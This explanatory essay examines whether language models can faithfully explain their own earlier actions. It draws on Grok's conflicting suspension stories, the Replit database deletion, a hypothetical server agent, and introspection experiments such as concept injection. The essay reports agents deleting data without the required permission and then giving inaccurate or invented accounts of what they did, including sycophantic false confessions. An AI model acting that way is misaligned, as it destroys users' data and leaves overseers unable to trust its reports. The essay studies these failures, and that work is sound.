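Musk's remark seems to fit the account of a platform error best, but it does not rule out some of the others. If many users reported a post about Gaza and X's moderation system wrongly treated it as hate speech, Musk could fairly call that a dumb error, and Grok's answers about Gaza and hate-speech rules would both be right about the trigger. Musk also had an interest in making the incident sound minor. One of Grok's six accounts may therefore be correct, but readers who saw all of them could not tell which, and someone who saw a single confident reply would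 not have known the others existed.

The censorship account mixes public facts with a guess about motive. Grok told AFP that xAI was "constantly fiddling with my settings" to avoid controversies that might drive away advertisers. xAI had changed Grok's instructions several times that year, and had said so, but those changes don't establish that advertisers influenced them or the suspension. The account also fits poorly with a post from the day before, in which Grok wrote that Musk "isn't directly controlling" something. The available quotation ends there.

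Grok could accurately describe the February and May instructions because xAI had placed the text of each in its context window. The suspension was a decision X made outside the model, and Musk's statement suggests that nobody had told Grok the reason. Without that reason, Grok had the user's question, any posts and news it could retrieve, and general knowledge of why platforms suspend accounts.

Several of the August answers seem to draw on such material. NDTV quotes one that describes the suspension as "echoing the July 2025 incident", and Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, found others that blamed a glitch or the events in July. Someone who had read the news about Grok could reasonably have guessed the same. The searches and posts behind each reply are not public, so it is impossible to tell which source led to which answer.

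Grok told an AFP reporter that an update in July had "loosened my filters" and made it less "politically correct", and that this led it to speak bluntly about Gaza, which triggered hate-speech flags. The claim about the update has some basis. xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt on July 8, but Willison was surprised to find it in Grok 4's prompt a few days later. Grok may have read the line in its own prompt in August or repeated news coverage of it. Either source would support the claim that such an instruction existed, but Grok could not have learned from either why X had suspended the account.

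## What does a model draw on when it explains an earlier action?

An agent that explains why it deleted a folder usually has the text of the session in which it acted, a source Grok lacked when it explained its suspension. The agent may also have traces of its own earlier calculations, but how much those contribute to the explanation is harder to establish.

### A ten-line session

Suppose a small company uses an agent to look after its server. One evening the agent makes a mistake, and its context window then holds ten entries:

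1. The system prompt tells the agent to keep the server running and to ask before it deletes anything.
2. The user asks for more disk space before the backup starts at 2 a.m.
3. The agent writes in its chain of thought that it should look for the largest folders.
4. The agent runs a command that lists folders by size.
5. The result shows that the disk is 97% full and that the largest folder, "invoices_tmp", takes up 40 gigabytes.
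6. The agent writes in its chain of thought that "tmp" usually means temporary, so the folder is safe to remove.
7. The agent runs a command that deletes "invoices_tmp".
8. The result shows that the command succeeded and that the disk is now 57% full.
9. The agent reports that it has freed up space by removing temporary files.
10. The user replies that the folder held the company's scanned invoices, and asks why the agent deleted it and whether it was rushing to beat the backup.

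The agent looks up the hosting company's help page and then writes an explanation of six sentences.

| Sentence in the explanation | Where it probably comes from |
|---|---|
| "I deleted invoices_tmp to free up disk space." | The session: entries 2 and 7 |
| "My instructions told me to ask first, and I didn't." | The session: entry 1, and the lack of any question before entry 7 |
| "I assumed that 'tmp' meant the files were temporary." | Entry 6, if the model still has it; otherwise entry 5 and general knowledge of folder names |
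| "I was rushing to finish before the backup." | The wording of the question in entry 10 |
| "It's easy to skip a safety check when you are focused on a goal." | General knowledge of how people make mistakes |
| "Your hosting company keeps deleted files for seven days." | The search result |

The model reconstructs most of this from the context window, much as a new employee would from the same ten entries. If entry 6 is still available, the sentence about "tmp" can repeat a reason the model wrote before the deletion. Otherwise, the model has to guess the reason from the folder's name. The guess happens to be good, and the wording is the same either way, so the user can't tell whether the model is repeating an earlier reason or guessing.

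The user supplied the motive in the fourth sentence. Nothing the agent wrote before the deletion mentions the backup or a lack of time. Language models tend toward sycophancy, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) lists among the reasons people find models' explanations of themselves so plausible. Experiments have measured how much the wording of a question can influence an explanation.

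The fifth sentence is true of people but offers no evidence about this agent, and a reader may not notice this. A model's training text contains many accounts of mistakes, including engineers' reports on lost data, so the model can give a typical human reason for almost any error.

A model with a complete transcript can still be wrong about the cause of an action, because the transcript does not show which parts of the text mattered. Suppose a tester reran the task without the instruction to keep the server running, and the agent then asked before deleting anything. That instruction would have contributed to the deletion, but none of the six sentences mentions it, even though it was in entry 1.

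### Stored keys and values

Some researchers argue that a model cannot do better than this kind of reconstruction. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that language models "lack access to the internal processes" behind their outputs. They cite Sarkar's argument that a model produces an explanation by the same process as any other output, without extra information about how it made the earlier prediction. A model keeps no separate record of its reasons, but "lack access" is too strong when the same model is still working in the same session.

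Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer, which processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and from that list it also computes two more, called the key and the value. The value holds information that later tokens can use, and the key helps determine how much of it they use.

When the model works on a new token, it computes a third list, the query (q), and compares it with the keys (k) of the tokens so far. It turns the matches into weights that add up to 1:

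weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here q·kᵢ measures how well the query matches the key of token i, and d is the number of entries in each key. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. Engineers call this step attention. If "tmp" has a weight close to 1, nearly all the information the new token picks up in this step comes from it.

In every layer after the first, a token's key and value also reflect what the model computed from the text before it. When the model worked out which folder name to write in the delete command, intermediate results of that computation went into the keys and values just before the name. The model can attend to those keys and values when it later writes "I assumed that 'tmp' meant the files were temporary," so the processing that selected the folder can influence the sentence that explains the selection.

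Models usually assign probabilities to many possible next tokens, and other software then picks one partly at random. This random draw leaves no trace except the chosen token.

Servers store keys and values only temporarily. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives five minutes and one hour as the available lifetimes for cached prompts, which let the server avoid processing the same text again. If the user asks about the invoices the next morning, the server probably has to recompute the keys and values. With the same model and exactly the same text, the results are practically identical, because a token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it. The recomputed keys and values therefore serve an explanation about as well as stored ones would.

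Nothing ensures that the explanation uses any of this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, contrasts language models with MYCIN, an early medical program that followed explicit rules. Such a program can display the rule it executed, so its design ensures that the explanation comes from the action's cause.

A transformer's attention may favor the stored results of the earlier decision, but it may equally favor the folder name or the user's remark about rushing. Training does little to favor the stored results, because a sentence about "tmp" reads just as well if the model takes it from the visible name, and raters can't tell the difference. The stored results may also help the model predict text without being in a form it can describe in words. Based on evidence from introspection experiments, Barez and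 colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### What breaks the path

Many ordinary features of chatbots cut this path or weaken it, and users may not notice.

If the user opens a new chat and asks about the invoices, the model has neither the text of the old session nor anything it computed there, because each request to a model is "independent and stateless", as OpenAI puts it. Pasting in the transcript restores the visible text, but the model now reads it as a quotation inside a user's message, without the hidden reasoning, so it computes different keys and values than it did in the old session.

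Changing models has a similar effect. The user may pick another model during a conversation, or the product may switch automatically, for example after the first model refuses a request. The new model has different parameters and computes its own keys and values from the transcript. It can still write "I assumed," but it is explaining what another model did. Replit's agent ran on two Claude models, so the model that wrote about panic may not have been the one that ran the database command.

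The hidden reasoning may also be lost in the switch. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, only the model that produced a piece of reasoning and certain other models can read it. On Anthropic's platform, a conversation keeps its earlier reasoning when it moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 but loses it when it moves the other way. OpenAI allows models to reuse reasoning only within a family, so GPT-5.6 models can share it, but not with GPT-5.5. Even when the reasoning carries over, the new model receives it as text, without the keys and values that the old model computed.

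Reasoning can also disappear while the same model keeps answering. In late 2026, the two companies had these defaults:

| Developer | Models that keep reasoning from earlier turns | Models that use only the current turn's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 and later; Sonnet 4.6 and later; Haiku 5.5; all Fable and Mythos models | Older Opus and Sonnet models; Haiku models up to 4.5 |
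| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 models | Models released before GPT-5.6 |

Developers can change many of these defaults. For example, OpenAI also supports the longer-lasting setting on GPT-6.1 Sol. Whether a model keeps its earlier reasoning also depends on the developer's software. Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to send back encrypted records of a Gemini model's reasoning with each new request, so that the model keeps its full context from one turn to the next.

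When Anthropic's servers remove old reasoning, the model processes the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there". It recomputes the keys and values for everything that came after the removed text, so removing entries 3 and 6 from the ten-line session also changes what the model computes at entry 7, the delete command. The model now processes a transcript in which an agent lists some folders and then deletes one without stating a reason, so it no longer repeats the calculation that led to the command.

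This probably affected the best-known explanation of 2025, which Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin after deleting a database. The agent used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which belong to the older group. Under Anthropic's rule, any hidden reasoning from the turn in which the agent deleted the database would have been removed when Lemkin asked about the deletion, unless Replit's software worked differently. Visible output, such as the remark that the database appeared empty, would have stayed. If so, the agent no longer had any hidden reasoning from before its command when it wrote that it had panicked.

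Newer models that keep their reasoning have more to draw on, but users can't easily check how they use it. Anthropic never shows customers the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary, but a different model writes it, and the answering model doesn't receive it. A user who compares the explanation with the summary is comparing the work of two models. Asking for the reasoning directly may not help, because on several recent Claude models Anthropic may refuse a request to put the internal reasoning in the answer.

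Compaction, which summarizes long sessions, creates another problem. In the simplest method, which Anthropic recommends, the next request contains only the summary and the user's new message. The model's earlier reasoning is gone, and it "thinks afresh" on the shortened conversation. Suppose the summary of the first nine entries reads, "Freed up disk space before the backup by removing temporary files." This repeats the agent's mistake as fact. When the user asks about the invoices, the model can no longer see the folder sizes, the delete command or its reasoning about "tmp". It may well deny that it touched any invoices, and nothing in its context window would contradict the denial.

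A developer can reduce this risk by asking for summaries that preserve exact commands and the reasons stated at the time, but the user may still be unable to read them. OpenAI shortens conversations into an encrypted item that keeps "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens and that people are not meant to interpret. Some of the original messages may remain alongside it.

### How general knowledge fills the gaps

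A model that has lost part of the record can still write a complete explanation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, offers a way to describe what it lacks. He defines an "observability gap" between the causes of an outcome and the signals available to whoever explains it:

gap = 1 − I(O; C) ÷ H(C)

C stands for the true causes and O for the observable signals. H(C) measures how uncertain the causes are before anyone looks at the signals, and I(O; C) measures how much of that uncertainty the signals remove. The gap ranges from 0, when the signals fully determine the causes, to 1, when they give no information about them.

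Chacón Sartori tested language models on two technical tasks rather than on their own past actions. In compiler optimization, the models chose settings for the program that turns source code into machine instructions. They could observe little of what determined the speed of the result, and their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other task, the models chose settings for training a machine-learning system and could observe much more. Their explanations were then right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to pick out the wrong ones. The combined difference of 61 points has a wide margin of error, from about 33 to 91, and two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

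The measure fits the ten-line session well, though he designed it for something else. The full transcript leaves some uncertainty about why the agent deleted the folder, and the one-line summary leaves far more. Careful reasoning cannot recover information that is no longer in the model's context window. The model can still describe how such mistakes usually happen, and that explanation may read as smoothly as one based on the full transcript.

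### The substitution argument

To get a sense of how much an explanation depends on the model's knowledge of itself, we can imagine giving the ten entries to another company's model and asking it why the agent deleted the folder. It would probably answer that the agent took "tmp" to mean temporary and ignored the instruction to ask first. With "I" in place of "the agent", that answer is close to the original explanation.

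A model has privileged access if it knows something about its own workings that an outside observer with the same text doesn't. According to the substitution argument, if an outsider can explain the deletion equally well from the same text, the original model's explanation is no evidence that it has privileged access. The word "I" is also no reason to trust an explanation more, since any model can write in the first person about any transcript.

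Researchers use similar comparisons to test tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents predicted how a model would behave under changed conditions. Agents with such tools did no better than agents that had only the transcript. The survey also cites Li and colleagues, who showed that a system can pass standard tests of describing a model's internal states without access to those states. Neither study examined a chatbot explaining its own mistake, but both suggest that text alone may be enough for a success that seems to require inside knowledge. Researchers should therefore check whether an outsider with only the text can do as well before they credit inside knowledge.

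The argument does not prove that the original model did not use its stored keys and values, because it may have used them and reached a conclusion that the text also supports. The folder name makes the answer so obvious that access to the keys and values could hardly improve it. A case with a less obvious answer would be more informative. For example, if reruns showed that the instruction to keep the server running had been decisive, and the original model named that instruction while outside models kept citing "tmp", the original model's advantage would need explaining.

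The comparison also depends on what "equally good" means. Testers need to establish the cause independently, for example by rerunning the task, and then count how often each model's explanations match it. It would be a mistake to let readers choose the more convincing explanation instead. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

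Both models must also have the same text, which is difficult to arrange with commercial products. The original model may still have entry 6 in its context window, while a competitor's model can't read that entry because the original model's developer encrypts it. If the original model then gives the better explanation, the extra text may be the reason. A tester who uses OpenAI's newer models can avoid this problem by choosing the setting that withholds reasoning from earlier turns.

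A different model is a fairer substitute than a second copy of the same model, which would not count as an outsider because it would compute practically the same keys and values from the same context window. Even so, a different model may have learned similar habits from similar training text, which could partly explain its success.

If the original model still gives the more accurate explanation after all these precautions, it may be because it faced the same choice again. With the folder list in its context window, it tends to treat "tmp" as temporary, so it gives that as its reason. An outside model with different tendencies would explain the action less accurately. The original model would then have privileged access to its own tendencies without having observed the earlier decision. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change what happened inside the model while leaving the text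 the same, then check whether the explanation changes.

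## Can a language model observe its own past processing?

Checking a model's account of its own processing requires separate evidence of what happened inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) provides such evidence for one very simple task, adding 36 and 59. The researchers used tools that pick out patterns of activity linked to particular concepts to follow the calculation through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, the other worked out its last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

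Claude got the sum right, but its explanation didn't describe the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums "in its head". If so, it would probably have described carrying the 1 whatever method it used.

The tools capture only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, so researchers can't use them to rule out a carrying step in the part they miss. Researchers also needed a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent's session can contain far more text.

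Using the same tools, the researchers did find written reasoning that matched the processing. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they found a pattern for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation, and they found no sign of one.

### Habits and past decisions

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published evidence that a model's explanation can leave out what determined its answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and later studies as evidence that explanations sometimes fail in this way systematically. Systematic omissions are harder to catch than random ones, because a user who asks repeatedly may get explanations that all leave out the same factor.

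In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could at least predict its own behavior better than another model could. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), they trained some models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations and trained other models to predict that same behavior. The models predicted themselves better than the other models did, which Binder and colleagues took as a sign of privileged access.

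Siyuan Song and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2025. They argued that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would produce.

Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

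A model could know that it tends to treat "tmp" folders as disposable without having any trace of a particular deletion. Lindsey prefers to call such knowledge self-modeling and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. A report is introspection in this sense only if the state it describes causes the report and the model doesn't simply infer that state from text or general knowledge.

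### Planting a word in a model

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to test a model for introspection by putting something inside it himself and asking the model whether it noticed. He therefore didn't first have to work out what was going on inside the model. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* presented the results in October 2025.

To plant the word "bread", Lindsey needed a pattern of activations that stood for bread. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. This left a list of numbers, v. While the model processed a new prompt, he added v to its activations, h, at one layer:

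h′ = h + α·v

Here α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt text stays the same, so a reader can't tell from it whether an injection took place.

The new prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model reported a thought before using the injected word and named the thought correctly. A model that used the word first could have learned about the injection by reading its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

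Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. None of Anthropic's publicly available Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

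In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model wrote that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model denied the injection even though the injection had influenced its words. An agent could likewise deny a factor that had affected its behavior.

The model also did much worse without a description of what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected word. A user who asks an agent about a mistake can't tell it what to look for either, because the user doesn't know what happened inside the model.

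Lindsey's experiment could verify only that a model had detected an injected thought and named it correctly. Successful answers sometimes included other details, such as Opus 4.1's description of one thought as "overly intense", and he warns that these may be embellishments.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about a past action. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word it had thought about while reading. He then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", a technique developers call prefilling. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident, models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

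This answer alone proves little, because anyone who reads the transcript can see that "bread" is an odd response. Lindsey therefore repeated the test with the same text, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident significantly less often, and in many cases accepted it as its own.

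Lindsey ran several controls:

- He injected an unrelated word, to check that the effect did not come from the disturbance as such. The matching word had a larger effect.
- He injected the matching word later, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant to say it. This did not have a similar effect, so the timing mattered.
- He asked the model to repeat the sentence, to check that the injection had not simply overwritten the text.

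These results are evidence that a model can use traces of its past processing. Lindsey suggests that the model checks whether the word in the transcript fits what it had computed before the reply, including its prediction of the next word. The stored keys and values would make this possible. An outside model with only the transcript could not have told the two versions of the test apart, so the substitution argument does not explain the difference.

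The same experiment also shows how misleading such access can be. Lindsey had typed "bread" himself, so a model that said it had meant the word was wrong. Its answer depended on a real internal state, but he had planted that state. The model also made up reasons why the word had come to mind. In one of his two examples, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it. In the other, the model confidently gave a plausible one.

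The injections worked best slightly more than halfway through the model's layers, while the detection test worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two tests probably rely on different mechanisms. A model that can tell whether it meant a word may therefore be unable to report anything else about the same moment.

An agent might use a similar check to recognize a command that other software had inserted into its transcript, though Lindsey tested single words rather than commands. The check also would not show the user why the agent chose a command that was its own.

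### Apples

Lindsey tested his employer's models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 words, including the 50 from Lindsey's main experiments.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right word | Reported a thought without an injection |
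|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |

The ranges come from injections at different layers, and the percentages leave out garbled and off-topic answers.

Qwen named a specific wrong word 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever word the researchers had injected. If the models had a vague impression of the injected word, we would expect wrong guesses with related meanings, such as "cake" for "bread".

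Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a standard example of a word. When Lederman and Mahowald asked it to "name a word", without any injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. But Llama gave "apple" only 0.01%, so this default can't explain why Llama guessed "apple" too. The researchers leave that question open.

They also tried to separate noticing an injection from naming it. In one experiment, they placed the injected word in the conversation beforehand, as if Qwen had said it. This raised the rate at which Qwen named the word correctly by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the right word much less often when the injection was in the middle and later layers.

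The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right word because the injection keeps making that word more likely as the model writes.

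Some researchers dispute that the content is out of reach. In 2026, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that after the injection ended, a model's stored keys and values still held enough information about the injected word to distinguish it from other words in a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may persist even if the model doesn't recognize it as something that happened to it.

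### A retracted reading

Lederman and Mahowald also tried harder than Lindsey to rule out a tendency to say yes. They kept the prompt's wording as similar as possible but asked about things that could not be true. At one setting, Qwen reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of its coherent answers, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect. But injections clearly make Qwen more likely to agree with strange claims in prompts of this kind.

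They also asked the models whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model, which the models had no evidence about. At many layers, the models reported such injections as often as injections into themselves, but at some early layers Qwen reported them much less often. An earlier version of the paper cited that gap as evidence that Qwen had "direct access" to its own state.

Lederman and Mahowald later became less confident in this interpretation because the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they wrote a similarly long prompt about Qwen itself, its reports fell to about the same low level, which suggests that the length had caused the gap. With a short prompt about another model, part of the gap returned. They say this somewhat supports their original interpretation, but they remain less sure of it because the results depend so much on the prompt.

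The long prompt given to Qwen contained a conversation with a researcher, followed by a question about whether the researcher had injected a thought into Qwen. This resembles the usual situation after a mistake, when a model answers a question about what happened with a record of it available. Qwen's low detection rate in that format is therefore discouraging, although the prompt's length may matter more than its focus on the past.

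In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found the basic effect more stable. The models they tested detected injections at moderate rates across a variety of prompts and never reported one that had not happened. Macar and colleagues also report that no single simple bias in the models' activations accounts for this. Lindsey advised the project, so it isn't an independent check on his work. In a summary of the study, Macar writes that base models, which have learned only to continue text, lack the ability, and that it emerges during the later training that turns them into assistants.

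### Training models to explain themselves

If later training can produce some introspection by accident, developers may be able to produce more of it on purpose. Li and colleagues tried this by training models to describe what patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. For a pattern that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description would be "city names". Existing interpretability tools supplied the descriptions for training.

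The researchers trained several models to describe the same Llama model, to see whether it would explain itself best.

| Model that gives the descriptions | Score on new patterns | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model under study | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
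| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Both scores have a maximum of 100. The first is another language model's rating of how well a description matches a reference. The second measures how well the description predicts when the activation is strong.

Without the training, the best of five attempts by Llama 3.1 8B scored only 40.1 on new patterns. With it, the model did better than Qwen and, on whole activations, much better than the larger Llama. Li and colleagues see this advantage as evidence of privileged access. But the model's two closest relatives did about as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. This fits Song's explanation of Binder's results. The larger Llama also improved, from 63.9 to 74.1 on new patterns, when the researchers first aligned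 the two models' activations.

The researchers also gave the model the pattern to describe, so the task left out the hardest part of explaining a past action, which is finding the relevant pattern in one's own processing. They kept the model under study fixed while they trained a copy to explain it, and they acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a model can say why it gave an answer. They gave a model, usually Qwen3-8B, a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and asked how its answer would change without the hint. They checked its prediction by removing the hint and running the question again. They also asked how the model's moral judgments changed when a story was told in the first person, and how its refusals depended on the user's stated role.

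Training a model to explain its behavior can also change that behavior, which makes the training explanations out of date. To limit this, Guo and colleagues trained the model to minimize two things at once:

total loss = error in explanations + λ × change in behavior

The weight λ determines how strongly the training discourages changes in behavior. Some behavior still changed. The training explanations all described the original model, so a model that had only memorized them would have kept describing its old behavior. But where the old and new behavior required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behavior in 79% of cases with hints, 82% with moral judgments and 63% with refusals. When the researchers set λ to zero, the explanations fit the original model better than the trained one.

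To find the source of the match inside the model, they also copied activations from one prompt into another, one position at a time, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Changes that strongly affected one usually strongly affected the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model they trained with λ at zero. The explanations therefore seem to draw on the same computation as the answers.

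This is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the model remembers an earlier decision. The request for an explanation includes the multiple-choice question and the hint, so the model can work through them again and predict what it would do. Guo and colleagues say they are not claiming that models have metacognitive awareness or complete access to their internal computations. A good prediction could be just as useful to a user, provided the model and the context are the same as when the mistake happened.

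### "Why did you delete it?"

None of these experiments asked an agent to explain a command it had run, but they do suggest how much weight such an explanation deserves. Lindsey's detection test gives a rough idea of what it means when a model fails to mention something. Suppose that a model detects 20% of injections, answers "no" to the rest and never raises a false alarm. If the researcher injects a thought in half of the trials, the chance that a "no" is wrong is:

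(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The chance of an injection was 50% before the answer, so the researcher learns very little from the "no." Similarly, if an agent's explanation for deleting a folder does not mention the instruction to keep the server running, the omission is weak evidence that the instruction played no part.

A "yes" in the detection test is much stronger evidence, because false alarms were so rare. An answer to "Why did you delete it?" is weaker evidence. In Lindsey's test, a model could say that it detected nothing, but someone who asks "why" assumes there is a reason to report, and a model can nearly always supply one. The model also has to identify the content of a past state, and Qwen kept answering "apple" when asked to do that.

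The cause of a deletion is also more complicated than a single word. It may involve the folder's name, a nearly full disk, an instruction, and how the model weighed them. Lindsey lists it as an open question whether models can detect injected representations of whole statements or preferences.

Replit's agent claimed that it had panicked. Claude Opus 4, one of the models behind that agent, was among the two most successful in Lindsey's experiments, so it would be wrong to dismiss the claim by saying that such a model can't introspect at all. But the experiments don't support the claim either. Opus 4.1 sometimes claimed to have emotional reactions to the injected patterns, and Lindsey says his experiment wasn't designed to show whether those claims had any basis.

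A user can ask a question closer to what researchers have tested, such as "Would you have deleted the folder if nobody had told you to keep the server running?" This question names one possible factor, lets the model say that the factor made no difference, and has an answer that a tester can check by rerunning the task. Guo's results suggest that training can make models better at answering such questions. Li and colleagues caution that models cannot always explain themselves without that training.

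## Do explanations of errors follow the cause or the question?

People who ask a chatbot about a mistake usually know that something went wrong and say so in the question. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, recreated this situation with six language models. Lee gave them a task that several of them failed badly, revealed the right answer and asked each model what had led it to its own answer.

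Three community-college students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the exam prompt "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The youngest wrote the most formal answer, which called happiness a concept with numerous interpretations, while the oldest wrote about hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to a label giving the writer's age and gender, and rate their confidence.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
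|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random guessing would give 33%. The accuracy and confidence figures come from sessions in which Lee told the models nothing about the source of the texts. The 603 explanations come from those sessions and two variations. In one, Lee introduced the texts as answers from a community-college biology final. In the other, Lee reminded the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience.

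Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed the text or the setup, or stood by the original reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 wrote three of them. This may understate how often models blame outside causes for their errors, because Lee searched for set word patterns, which can miss blame phrased differently. Lee also asked for an explanation after every session, including those in which the model had been right. Claude Fable 5, for example, matched all three texts correctly in 33 of 36 sessions without source information, so it often had no error to explain.

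### Confession without correction

DeepSeek V4 criticized itself far more than the other models. Of its 114 explanations, 68 mentioned stereotyping and 108 began by thanking the user. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident model when it had no information about the source. Lee calls this "confession without correction". Each session started from scratch, so the phrase does not mean that the model failed to learn from its confessions.

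DeepSeek V4's confession may well be true. It attributed the 17-year-old's text to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions without source information, as we would expect if it took formal writing as a sign of age. But anyone who saw its guesses next to the correct labels could offer the same diagnosis. Nor did similar error rates lead to similar amounts of confession, since GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate but mentioned stereotyping only twice. Models seem to differ in how they talk about mistakes, whatever caused them. The link between heavy self-criticism and poor judgment rests on one model and three short texts, so it may not hold elsewhere.

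One part of the experiment did identify a cause. When Lee said the texts came from a biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. A faithful explanation of those extra errors would mention the biology final. Lee's word counts do not include such mentions, but the raw answers are public, so other researchers could check.

The reminder about audience, given before the reveal, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but did not detectably help DeepSeek V4, even though DeepSeek V4 could fluently describe much the same problem after the reveal.

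### Questions that contain part of the answer

Lee's models at least received true information about their errors, whereas users often guess at what went wrong. "Why did you ignore my instructions?" assumes that the agent had the instructions, disregarded them and had a reason for doing so. Linguists call such assumptions presuppositions, because any direct answer to the question accepts them. If compaction had removed the instructions from the context window, or the agent had misread them, "I put speed ahead of your instructions" would be a false confession with an invented motive.

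Models often leave false presuppositions unchallenged. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) asked models questions that presupposed factual claims with varying strength. When the presupposition was strongest, models that reason before answering failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, and in about 12% it had made up evidence. An agent with its own transcript in the context window has a better chance of catching a false claim, but only if the transcript contains the relevant fact and the model uses it.

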